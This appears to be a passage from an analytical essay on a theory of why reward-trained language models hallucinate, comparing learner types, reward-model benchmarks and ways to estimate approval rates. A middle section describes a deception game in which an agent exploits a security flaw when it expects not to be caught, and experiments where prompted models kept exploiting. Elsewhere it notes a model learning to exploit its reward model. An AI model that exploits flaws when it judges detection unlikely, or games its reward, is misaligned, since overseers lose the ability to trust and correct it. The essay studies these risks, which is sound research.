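When either rate is exactly 0.5, hallucination is always rationalizable, so both inequalities in the theorem must be strict. Xu and colleagues identify which single answers are equilibria in each of these cases. The last column below adds what happens to a learner with full memory that picks at random when the points are tied. This result follows from the same random walk as before.

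| Approval rates | Single answers that are equilibria | Long-run behaviour with full memory |
|---|---|---|
| p_T = p_F = 0.5 | Both | Keeps switching, and the share of false answers never settles |
| p_T = 0.5, p_F < 0.5 | Truth | Keeps returning to hallucination, but its share shrinks to zero |
| p_F = 0.5, p_T < 0.5 | Hallucination | Keeps returning to truth, but its share shrinks to zero |
| p_F = 0.5, p_T > 0.5 | Both | Settles on truth |
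| p_T = 0.5, p_F > 0.5 | Both | Settles on hallucination |

A real reward model is unlikely to have a rate of exactly one half, but these cases show that the theorem's terms can be a poor guide to what the learner does. When p_F is 0.5 and p_T is higher, hallucination counts as an equilibrium because a learner that always hallucinates is indifferent between hallucination and truth. But with probability one, chance eventually puts truth ahead permanently.

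### Many prompts

A reward model may judge answers more accurately on some prompts than on others, so Xu and colleagues extend the theorem by giving each prompt x its own rates, p_T(x) and p_F(x). Hallucination is rationalizable on any prompt where p_F(x) is at least 0.5 or p_T(x) is at most 0.5, so the condition for truth must hold for each prompt separately.

This condition can hold for the average approval rates and still fail on some prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts ask about familiar facts, with approval rates of 0.9 for truth and 0.1 for falsehood. The other 10% ask about obscure facts, with rates of 0.8 for truth and 0.6 for falsehood. The average rates are 0.89 and 0.15, well inside the truth-only region, but the learner can still settle on hallucination for the obscure questions.

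The proof applies the single-prompt theorem to each prompt in turn, which assumes that the learner keeps a separate θ for every prompt. This is a strong assumption about a language model, since training on one question usually affects its answers to others. At the opposite extreme, a learner with a single θ for all prompts would pool its points, and the theorem would apply to the average rates.

Pooling would help in the example above, because the evidence from familiar questions would lead the learner to answer the obscure ones truthfully too. But it can also hurt. Suppose half the prompts have rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and the other half 0.7 and 0.9. The averages are 0.8 and 0.6, so a learner with one θ can lock in to hallucination everywhere, even on the prompts with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, where a separate θ would have led it to the truth. A real language model presumably lies somewhere between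 having one θ for all prompts and having a separate θ for each, and the prompt-by-prompt condition describes only the second case.

### What the renaming carries over

In the sycophancy version, a user states a mistaken belief and the learner either agrees or corrects it. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination has the same structure, with fluency in place of agreement and accuracy in place of honesty. They are right mathematically, because the proof does not depend on what the actions are. It requires that there are two actions, that the reward is 1 or 0, and that the learner assumes the two approval rates sum to one.

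The one-axis assumption is more plausible for sycophancy than for hallucination, however. A reply cannot both endorse a user's mistake and correct it, so a learner might well treat approval of one as evidence against the other. But an answer can be both polished and true, like "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869", and a learner would see many such answers in training. The hallucination model leaves these out and includes only a polished false answer and a true one that may be less fluent. A learner often rewarded for polished true answers would have less reason to assume that rewarding polish means penalizing truth.

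## How does this compare with an ideally informed learner?

The informed learner knows both approval rates, so it tells the truth whenever p_T is higher than p_F. Its past answers don't affect this choice, because it has nothing left to learn. Xu and colleagues use this learner as their benchmark and treat the gap between it and the one-axis learner as the loss due to misspecification.

### Half the square against a quarter

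Every possible reward model is a point in a square, with p_F along one side and p_T along the other. The informed learner tells the truth in half of the square, while the one-axis learner is certain to become truthful in only a quarter of it.

| Part of the square | Share of the area | Informed learner | One-axis learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_T > 0.5 > p_F | 1/4 | Truth | Truth |
| p_T > p_F > 0.5 | 1/8 | Truth | Locks in to either answer |
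| 0.5 > p_T > p_F | 1/8 | Truth | Keeps switching |
| p_F > p_T > 0.5 | 1/8 | Hallucination | Locks in to either answer |
| 0.5 > p_F > p_T | 1/8 | Hallucination | Keeps switching |
| p_F > 0.5 > p_T | 1/4 | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Xu and colleagues stress the second and third rows, where misspecification shrinks the safe region. They give less attention to the fourth and fifth rows, where it helps. With approval rates of 0.6 for truth and 0.8 for falsehood, an informed learner always hallucinates. A one-axis learner with no initial preference has a 23% chance of settling permanently on the truth, the same as its chance of settling permanently on hallucination when the rates are reversed. So the one-axis model has no built-in bias towards falsehood. In half of the square, it makes the outcome depend on the learner's history, which can lead to either truth or hallucination.

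The areas show how strict the two conditions are, not how likely a reward model is to meet them. Developers' reward models may cluster anywhere, so a quarter of the area could contain nearly all of them or almost none.

### The margin has to exceed the error

The two conditions are more closely related than they look. Let the margin be p_T − p_F, the reward model's lead for truth, and let the error be p_T + p_F − 1, the amount by which the learner's assumption about the sum is off. Then p_T is above one half when the margin plus the error is positive, and p_F is below one half when the margin is larger than the error. Together these give a condition that Xu and colleagues do not state but that is equivalent to theirs:

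p_T − p_F > |p_T + p_F − 1|

An informed learner needs only a margin above zero, while a one-axis learner needs a margin larger than the size of its own error. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the margin is 0.5 and the error is 0.1, so truth is the only possible outcome. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the margin is 0.2 and the error is 0.4, so hallucination can persist.

When approval means that one of the two answers beats the other, the rates sum to one and the error is zero. The one-axis model is then exactly right, and both learners tell the truth under the same reward models. The penalty is small when the sum is close to one. For example, if the rates sum to 1.05, any margin above 0.05 is enough. We therefore learn little from knowing that a learner's model is wrong unless we also know how large the error is compared with how strongly the reward model favours truth.

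If a learner assumes some other sum, c, the cutoff is c/2 instead of one half, and the 1 in the inequality becomes c. The area in which truth is the only outcome is then (c/2) × (1 − c/2), which is largest when c is 1, so no fixed assumption covers more than a quarter of the square. A learner that assumed a sum of 1.6 would be safe in only 16% of it. Setting c separately for each reward model, to the actual sum of its two rates, would make the learner safe with every reward model that favours truth, which is half the square.

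A learner can also have a badly wrong model and still make the best choice. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who both fail to realise that their marginal tax rate rises with income. In a version with simple numbers, an effort of x earns an income of x, the tax on it is x²/4, and the burden of the effort is equivalent to losing x²/2 of income. The true marginal tax rate is x/2, so the best effort is 2/3. The first taxpayer believes that tax is a fixed proportion of income. She observes an average rate of x/4, takes it for the marginal rate, and chooses an effort of 0.8, which is too high. The second fits a straight line that need not pass through zero. He finds the correct slope at his own income and chooses 2/3, although he is wrong about the rest of the schedule.

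The second taxpayer is right about the one fact his decision depends on. For the one-axis learner, that fact is which of the two rates is higher, and it will learn exactly that from some datasets.

### What balanced data would do

Suppose that half of the learner's answers are true and half false. Its best-fitting belief is then

θ* = (p_F + 1 − p_T) / 2

This is below one half exactly when p_T is higher than p_F, which is the informed learner's condition. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the learner expects 60% approval for truth and 40% for falsehood. Both estimates are 20 points too low, so their order is still correct. In general, when the data are balanced, both estimates are off by half of the error in the same direction. The one-axis model causes problems only when the data are lopsided, as they are when a learner mostly repeats its favourite answer.

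In the lock-in region, a developer can cut the learner's chance of permanent hallucination at these rates from 23% to about 1% by forcing it to give 50 true and 50 false answers before letting it choose freely. The benefit is only temporary in the cycling region. With rates of 0.4 and 0.2, the same procedure gives truth a lead of about 20 points, but each true answer after that reduces the lead by 0.2 points on average, so it lasts for roughly 100 more answers.

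The learner could also reweight its data. When it gives true answers only 10% of the time, it collects 560 points for polish out of 1,000 and keeps hallucinating. If it counted each true answer nine times, it would have 540 points for polish from false answers and 180 from true ones, for a total of 720 out of 1,800, or 40%. It would then switch to true answers on the same data. However, an ordinary Bayesian learner has no reason to reweight, because under its model true and false answers are equally informative.

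Exploration that comes from the learner's own doubts is a weaker remedy. In Thompson sampling, a popular method of this kind, the learner draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, and acts as if it were correct. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze such a learner with two actions and two hypotheses that may both be false. If the best action differs between the hypotheses, three regimes are possible. The learner can settle permanently on either hypothesis, depending on chance. It can converge on the same hypothesis from any starting point. Or it can swing between the two forever, because acting on either hypothesis produces evidence against it.

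Dai and colleagues use rewards that follow a bell curve instead of being 1 or 0, but the cases still depend on which direction each action's data push the learner's belief. For a one-axis learner choosing between "polish pays" and "truth pays", those directions depend on whether p_F and p_T are above one half, which gives the same four regions. Exploration fades just when the learner would need it, since by the time it is 99% sure that "polish pays", it tries the truth only once in a hundred answers. Dai and colleagues show that a learner that settles on the wrong action, or never settles, falls behind the best action by an amount proportional to time.

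### One reward model in three regions

The standard for approval can move a reward model around the square without any change to its scores. Suppose a reward model gives the truthful answer 1.2 and the false answer 0.8, and approval means beating a reference answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these approval rates:

| Score of the reference | p_T | p_F | Sum | Region | One-axis learner with no initial preference |
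|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.46 | Lock-in | 40% chance of permanent hallucination |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | Truth only | Settles on truth |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.54 | Cycling | Hallucinates 41% of the time |

The informed learner answers truthfully in every row, but the one-axis learner is certain to do so only in the middle row, where the reward model approves truthful answers 55% of the time.

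An answer beats the reference more than half the time if and only if it scores higher than the reference. Truth is therefore the only possible outcome if and only if the reference scores above the false answer and below the true one. This range is as wide as the gap between the two answers' scores, which is 0.4 here. When the reference scores exactly halfway between the two answers, their win rates against it sum to one and the learner's model is correct.

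Developers train against references like this. According to *Generative Reward Models* (2024), early work on training from human feedback used the score of a reference answer as a baseline, with the reference either written by a person or sampled from the starting model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats the reference as the reward itself. When they trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on the raw scores, it learned to exploit the reward model, which drove its length-adjusted win rate against its own starting point down to 0.1%. With their version of the reward, the win rate reached 70.8%.

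Their learner starts as a copy of the model that wrote the reference answers, so its reward starts close to one half. This is a good starting point for a one-axis learner, but the reward may not stay there. If training improves the style of both canal answers enough to raise their scores by one point, to 2.2 and 1.8, while the reference stays at 1, their approval rates rise from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.77 and 0.69. The reward model still scores the correct date 0.4 points higher, but the pair has moved from the truth-only region into the lock-in region.

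A reference that improved along with the learner would avoid this. *RRC* (2026) describes a reward that counts how many of a small set of "anchor" answers a new answer beats. The method draws its anchors from a separate reference model, on the grounds that anchors taken from the learner's own current answers would make the standard of comparison a moving target. For a one-axis learner, the moving target looks preferable. If the anchors are an even mixture of the learner's own true and false answers, a truthful answer wins 55% of its comparisons and a false one 45%, however polished both have become. With any other mixture, truthful answers still win more than half of their comparisons and false ones less than half, provided the learner still produces some of each. This is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes fixed approval rates and here they change with the learner's behaviour.

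### Knowing the rates and being able to learn them

The informed learner already knows both rates, whereas a real learner has to discover them and may fail to do so even if it can represent the truth.

A flexible learner can hold any belief about p_T and, separately, any belief about p_F, so it is not misspecified under any reward model. Suppose it has given only false answers and the reward model has approved 60% of them. Every hypothesis with p_F at 0.6 fits these data perfectly, whatever its value for p_T. If the learner believes the one with p_T at 0.5, it will keep hallucinating even if the true value is 0.8. Esponda and Pouzo note that the best-fit calculation leaves beliefs about untried actions restricted only by the learner's set of hypotheses, and the flexible learner's set doesn't restrict them.

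For the flexible learner, hallucination is rationalizable at every point in the square, even if the reward model approves 99% of true answers and 1% of false ones, because the learner can always believe that true answers would do even worse. The one-axis learner infers from 1% approval for false answers that true ones get 99%, so it switches to true answers. By the strict test of rationalizability, the informed learner is safe from hallucination in half of the square, the one-axis learner in a quarter, and the flexible learner nowhere.

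That comparison overstates the flexible learner's trouble, since its hallucination depends on one particular belief, and other hypotheses that fit its data equally well would lead it directly to the truthful answer. But the danger isn't just an artifact of the definition. Suppose the rates are again 0.8 and 0.6, and a flexible learner starts by estimating each at 50% (a uniform prior, in Bayesian terms). It always gives the answer with the higher estimate and keeps its current answer when the estimates tie.

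- If its first answer is false, there is a one-in-three chance that its estimate for falsehood never drops below 50%, in which case it never tries the truth at all.
- If its first answer is true, there is a 20% chance that the reward model rejects it. The estimate for truth falls to a third, the learner switches, and with probability 79% it never comes back.

If a coin toss decides the first answer, these two routes alone give a 25% chance of permanent hallucination. The one-axis learner's chance was 23%, so the correct model does no better at these rates.

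The flexible learner lacks exploration, but it needs only a little. If it gives each answer at least 1% of the time forever, it will eventually learn both rates and prefer the truth whenever p_T is the higher of the two. The one-axis learner needed more than 25% true answers at these rates. Learning the rates can take a long time, though. Telling a rate of 0.51 from one of 0.49 with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 trials of each answer, which at 1% exploration means half a million answers.

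Esponda and Pouzo's general results depend on the same two conditions. The first is that the learner's hypotheses include the truth, and the second is that all the hypotheses that best fit its data agree about every action, tried or untried. When both hold, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which here means the informed learner's choice. If only the first holds, because the best-fitting hypotheses disagree about untried actions, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is guaranteed only to be a self-confirming equilibrium.

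We also cannot count on a learner to explore enough as a by-product of adjusting its behaviour. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a decision maker who learns a straight-line relationship, such as a firm learning how sales respond to advertising. The firm's model is correct and it rules nothing out in advance. It can learn the effect of advertising only by varying its budget, but if the budget is a smooth function of its current beliefs, then under mild conditions it almost never learns the true effect. As its beliefs settle, the budget settles too, and it stops varying enough before the firm has learned the effect. Kaji and colleagues apply this to AI agents that take over a recurring decision, and they expect such agents to maximise the payoff one period at a time. The result shows that constant small adjustments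 are a poor substitute for an experiment, but it is for actions on a continuous scale, so it does not carry over directly to a choice between two answers.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies agents who can switch from their current model to a rival. A wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true model, if it supports behaviour whose results it predicts exactly and the agent has a positive chance of settling into that behaviour. A one-axis learner locked in to hallucination fits this description. It expects 60% approval and gets 60%, so a correct model could not predict its results any better. Offering it the flexible model would therefore not be enough to stop it hallucinating.

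### Reshaping the learner's beliefs

Xu and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from their theory. They want developers to make AI systems safe by shaping what a system can believe, which they call Subjective Model Engineering, rather than by adjusting rewards, as developers do now. They argue that reward-based safety is brittle because a one-axis learner is safe only while p_T is above one half and p_F is below it. Any new context that pushes the rates out of that region makes hallucination rationalizable again. A learner that cannot form the beliefs that justify bad behaviour would stay safe in every context.

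Their main support comes from a separate model of deception. An agent can report honestly for a payoff of 10, or exploit a security flaw for a payoff of 100 if it isn't caught and −100 if it is. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. An agent that can only believe the chance is higher than that will never exploit the flaw, whatever the real risk, and one that can only believe it is lower will always exploit it, however often it is caught.

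They suggest three ways to build the agent that never exploits. A system could have a separate risk-assessing module whose output cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Developers could fill the early training data with examples of failure, ambiguity and caution. If researchers can identify the circuits in a network that encode a belief, such as the probability of detection, they could clamp or remove those circuits.

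In the experiment that accompanies the proposal, Xu and colleagues gave six language models instructions describing the beliefs they should hold, rather than using any of these methods. Each model then played the exploit game for 50 rounds at 11 levels of real risk. Models with optimistic instructions exploited almost every time, even as capture became certain, while those with pessimistic instructions almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models told to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60% exploited at rates between these two.

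These results are weak evidence for the theory. The optimistic instructions told the model to put the risk below 10% and rarely to update that belief, even after failures, so a model that kept exploiting was doing as instructed. The pessimistic instructions also made safety the model's highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its beliefs. The results show that instructions can override feedback over 50 rounds, but not that anyone can build the same limits into a network.

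Applied to hallucination, the proposal would mean a learner whose θ can never exceed, say, 0.4. Even if the reward model approved 90% of false answers and 20% of true ones, this learner would expect 60% approval for truth and would tell the truth. An informed learner would hallucinate. The proposal therefore goes beyond the benchmark, aiming for truthfulness across the whole square instead of half, by deliberately making the learner's model wrong. This wider aim is a better argument for the proposal than brittleness, because a learner with accurate beliefs about a bad reward model will learn to hallucinate. The drawback is that the learner no longer learns anything from the reward about the choice between truth and polish, so its truthfulness depends entirely on its own ability to tell which of its answers is true.

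Xu and colleagues also call belief-shaping a necessary condition for robust alignment. That is too strong for hallucination, because their own theorem shows that a reward model in the truth-only region is enough. A developer can sometimes reach that region by choosing a reference answer that scores between the true and the false one. Balanced data also work, without changing the scores or the beliefs. The criticism of brittleness does apply to the choice of reference, since a reference that scores between the two answers for one prompt can easily fail to do so for the next.

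Giving the learner a richer set of beliefs without adding exploration would be a mistake. The flexible learner has no misspecification left to correct, but without exploration it is no longer safe even in the quarter of the square where the one-axis learner was.

Belief-shaping is also brittle, because the safe floor of 45% in the deception model depends on the payoffs. If a successful exploit were worth 1,000 instead of 100, exploiting would be the better choice whenever the chance of capture was below 90%, and an agent built always to put that chance at 50% or more could start to exploit.

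## Where do actual reward models fall?

Most published tests of reward models record which of several answers gets the highest score. These tests can show that a reward model favours true answers, but usually not that it meets Xu and colleagues' condition of approving true answers more than half the time and false ones less than half. They also show where true answers have the smallest lead over false ones. One of these cases closely matches how the theory describes hallucination, in which a true answer that expresses some doubt is compared with a confident false one.

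### Hedged truths against confident falsehoods

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four collections: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (general questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). Three belong to the Skywork family, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major leaderboard at the time. The others were AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeBERTa, an older, weaker model.

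Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer, and the direct wrong answer last.

Hedging a correct answer reduced its win rate against a direct wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table shows how often the correct answer won, averaged over the four collections. The "direct" column adds each model's reported penalty back to its hedged win rate.

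| Reward model | Correct answer, direct | Correct answer, hedged | Hedged, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 49% |

The averages combine very different results across subjects. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher in only 26.5% of the mathematics comparisons, but in 66.8% of those from PlausibleQA, the collection closest to ordinary factual questions. The other two 8B models also usually scored it higher on PlausibleQA. The hedged correct answer lost more often than it won in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and collection.

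Marking down hedges has some justification. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, so a reward model that cannot check an answer can better predict whether it is correct by treating a hedge as a sign of error. But a hedge is a weak sign, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in that study had none.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already reported a similar bias. Leng, Huang and colleagues added a high or low confidence score to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was labelled as rejected in the original preference data. The researchers then trained a reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary training, using this reward model reduced one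 language model's calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right) by 6.44 points on school mathematics and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

Fein and colleagues also tested stated confidence, using the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions where it ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five, and almost zero for DeBERTa. The best current reward models therefore connect confidence with correctness only weakly.

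### Removing the penalty

The correction in the table's last column works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average these lists over hedged answers and over direct answers, then subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from every new answer's list:

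h_new = h − (p · h) p

If h were just (3, 4) and p were (0, 1), the result would be (3, 0), and the final layer could no longer use the second number. The method needs no retraining, and about 500 example questions per collection were enough for most of the tests.

After the correction, the average penalty for each model lay between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and the hedged correct answer lost more often than it won in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Average accuracy on a broader benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The correction mostly brings hedged correct answers back to the win rate that direct correct answers already had, and it does not help a reward model tell true answers from false ones.

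This treatment does not work on some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues could not remove this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. For the same question, p_F can therefore be higher when the user has already proposed the false answer.

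Correcting one bias in a reward model can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for length. The language model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. They recommend testing a corrected reward model on answers from a language model trained against it, as well as on a fixed benchmark.

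### Benchmarks for factual accuracy

The factuality test in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 475 prompts from real users. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so a reward model choosing at random would score 25%. Some inaccurate answers contain mistakes that language models made naturally, and others come from models that the team instructed to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled the answers for accuracy, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of cases where Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed about which answer was best.

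The top factuality score among the leading models listed was 87.2%. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 84.6%, Skywork-Qwen-8B 79.9% and AllenAI-Llama-8B 74.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, scored 75.5%.

A score of 84.6% means that the accurate answer beat all three rivals on 84.6% of prompts. On each of the other prompts it beat at most two of them, so it won between 84.6% and 94.9% of its individual comparisons.

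Malik and colleagues also found that natural errors are harder for reward models to detect than induced ones. They kept both kinds to have enough prompts, and slightly more than half of the prompts have induced errors. The scores therefore probably overstate how well reward models would detect hallucinations during training, since a learner's hallucinations are natural errors.

Small reward models can do much worse. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a 2026 paper, a standard reward model built on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 27.6% on the same test. The best alternative training method reported for that size raised the score to 51.0%.

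Another benchmark, RM-Bench, varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. In its hard cases, the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives these scores, for which chance is 50%:

| Reward model | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (older) | 88.9% | 42.1% |

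The older model has more than three times as many parameters as Skywork-Llama-8B, but when the wrong answer has the fancier style, it picks that answer more than half the time. The new debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* raised one reward model's score on the hard cases by 10.2 points, to 52.6%.

A reward model can do well on these benchmarks and still often score hedged correct answers below direct wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B gets about 85% on both RewardBench 2's factuality test and RM-Bench's hard cases, but in Fein and colleagues' tests it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 46% of the time.

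A reward model with a better benchmark score does not always train a language model better. Malik and colleagues trained language models against 17 reward models. Those well matched to the model being trained gave similar results, though their overall benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some higher-scoring reward models gave worse results because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained.

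Rewards designed for factuality also have flaws. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward called FactGRPO, which depends mainly on how many of an answer's claims have support. A true claim that does not address the question counts as much as a relevant one, so a model can raise its reward by adding irrelevant facts. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such padding. Another reward in the study favoured short answers.

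### What a ranking leaves open

The reward-model percentages above all describe rankings. The same ranking can put a reward model in the lock-in, cycling or truth-only region, depending on the reference answer.

The ranking limits the margin, p_T − p_F. If a reward model scores the true answer above the false one on 73% of prompts, it can approve the true answer alone on at most 73% of them and the false answer alone on at most 27%. The margin must therefore lie between −0.27 and 0.73, so it could be positive or negative.

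A ranking determines both probabilities only if approval means that one of the two answers beats the other. Under that definition, Fein and colleagues' figures for Skywork-Llama-8B give a hedged truth a p_T of 0.265 in mathematics and 0.668 on PlausibleQA, so p_F is 0.735 in mathematics and 0.332 on PlausibleQA. The same reward model therefore falls in the hallucination-only region for mathematics and the truth-only region for PlausibleQA.

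Adding uncertainty estimates to a ranking does not solve the problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that attach confidence bounds to reward models' predictions. It tests the calibration of preference probabilities, which are the chances that one answer beats another. Even from a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.73, we could not infer how often either answer meets some other standard.

### Verdicts on single answers

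Judges that pass or fail each answer separately give more useful data. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to judge whether a cited source supported a claim. Human reviewers checked the reference labels for all 624 cases. The sources supported 115 of the claims but not the other 509.

If we count a supported claim as true and a pass as approval, p_T is the share of supported claims that a judge passed, and p_F is the share of unsupported claims it passed. We calculated the rates below from the accuracy statistics that Leung and colleagues report. F1 is a common summary statistic that combines p_T with the share of passed claims that are supported.

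| Judge | F1 | p_T | p_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini is far more lenient. Leung and colleagues warn about such cases because a single accuracy score doesn't show which kind of mistake training would reinforce.

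All eight judges fall in the truth-only region, with p_T between 0.53 and 0.82 and p_F no higher than 0.14. But the strictest judges are close to the region's edge. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 63 of the 115 supported claims, so the 95% confidence interval for its p_T is about 0.46 to 0.64. If the true value were 0.46, a one-axis learner with full memory would keep switching and hallucinate about 8% of the time.

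These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than the one most reward models face because the judges had access to the cited source. The true and false claims were also not matched for subject or wording, which may explain some of the difference between p_T and p_F.

### Estimating the two probabilities

To estimate p_T and p_F for a particular reward model, a developer can start by collecting a true and a false answer to each prompt, matched for length, format and tone to isolate how much the reward model responds to truth. The developer should then add hedged versions, because the theory's hardest case compares a hedged true answer with a polished false one. The false answers should be mistakes the learner actually makes, since deliberately induced errors are easier to detect.

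The developer also needs a fixed meaning for "approved". Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference comparisons determine scores only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, so a cutoff of zero might be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. One solution is to choose a reference answer for each prompt and count an answer as approved if it scores higher than the reference. The references need to stay the same throughout, because changing them can move the reward model to another region. If the developer corrects a bias in the reward model, they also need to rescore the references.

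The estimates are then simple proportions:

p_T = approved true answers / all true answers

p_F = approved false answers / all false answers

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formulas for judges and calls them the true positive rate and false positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the equivalent quantities from answers that both people and the judge have labelled. It also criticises the usual practice of reporting results without confidence intervals.

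Those intervals matter most near one half. If a reward model approves the false answer on 92 of 200 prompts, the estimate of p_F is 0.46, with a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.53, so the developer cannot tell whether p_F is below one half. If p_T is 0.8, a one-axis learner with no initial preference has no chance of permanent hallucination when p_F is 0.46, but about an 8% chance when it is 0.53. With the same estimate from 600 prompts, the upper end of the interval would be just below 0.5. To have an 80% chance of ruling out one half when the true value is 0.46, the developer would need about 1,200 prompts.

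Even a precise average can mislead if p_F varies across prompts. Suppose p_F averages 0.40, but is 0.80 on 30% of prompts and about 0.23 on the rest. If p_T is 0.8 everywhere, the averages lie in the truth-only region. But a learner that has a separate belief for each prompt and starts with no preference has a 50% chance of hallucinating permanently on each prompt where p_F is 0.80, so it would end up hallucinating on about 15% of all prompts.

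Testing one false answer per prompt cannot reveal this pattern, because the reward model would approve about 40% of the answers whether every prompt had a rate of 0.40 or the rates were split. Testing 20 wordings of each false answer can reveal it, because the reward model would approve about 16 on a typical bad prompt and four or five on a typical good one. A cutoff of ten approvals would classify more than 99% of prompts correctly. Extra wordings do not replace extra prompts, however, because wordings of the same answer tend to pass or fail together.

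Testing a reward model on 200 prompts, with 20 wordings each of a true and a false answer, requires 8,000 scores, which take little compute. Most of the effort goes into finding out which answers are true.

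## What if the model does not know the true answer?

The two-answer theory assumes that the learner can tell the true answer from the false one, but often it can't. A language model that never learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 can only give its best guess at the date or say that it doesn't know.

### When a guess pays

Suppose the learner's best guess is right with probability q. The reward model approves a correct guess with probability p_C, a wrong guess with probability p_W, and an abstention with probability p_A. A guess therefore wins approval with probability

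q p_C + (1 − q) p_W

and guessing pays when this is greater than p_A. As long as p_C is higher than p_W, the condition becomes

q > (p_A − p_W) / (p_C − p_W)

Suppose a reward model approves 90% of correct guesses, 60% of wrong ones and 50% of abstentions. Guessing then has a higher expected approval rate than abstaining whenever the probability of being correct is above (0.5 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6), or −1/3. Every probability is above that threshold, so even a learner that is certain to be wrong is approved more often if it invents a date than if it abstains. If the reward model approved 75% of abstentions instead, the threshold would be 0.15/0.3, or one half.

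| p_A (with p_C = 0.9, p_W = 0.6) | Threshold for guessing |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Below zero, so always guess |
| 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | Above one, so never guess |

The learner goes from always guessing to always abstaining as p_A rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If p_W were 0.85, that range would shrink to five percentage points, and a developer would have to control p_A very precisely to set a particular threshold. So a reward model that barely separates right answers from wrong ones is also a poor tool for teaching a learner when to abstain.

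This calculation assumes an informed learner, which knows the three approval rates and its own chance of being right, so the hallucinations it predicts come from the reward model rather than from a misspecified learner. The two-answer condition does not prevent them. A reward model with p_C at 0.8 and p_W at 0.3 is well inside the truth-only region, but if it approves only a quarter of abstentions (p_A = 0.25), the learner will state the facts it knows and make up the rest. Reward models tend to penalize hedging, which suggests that a low p_A is a realistic worry.

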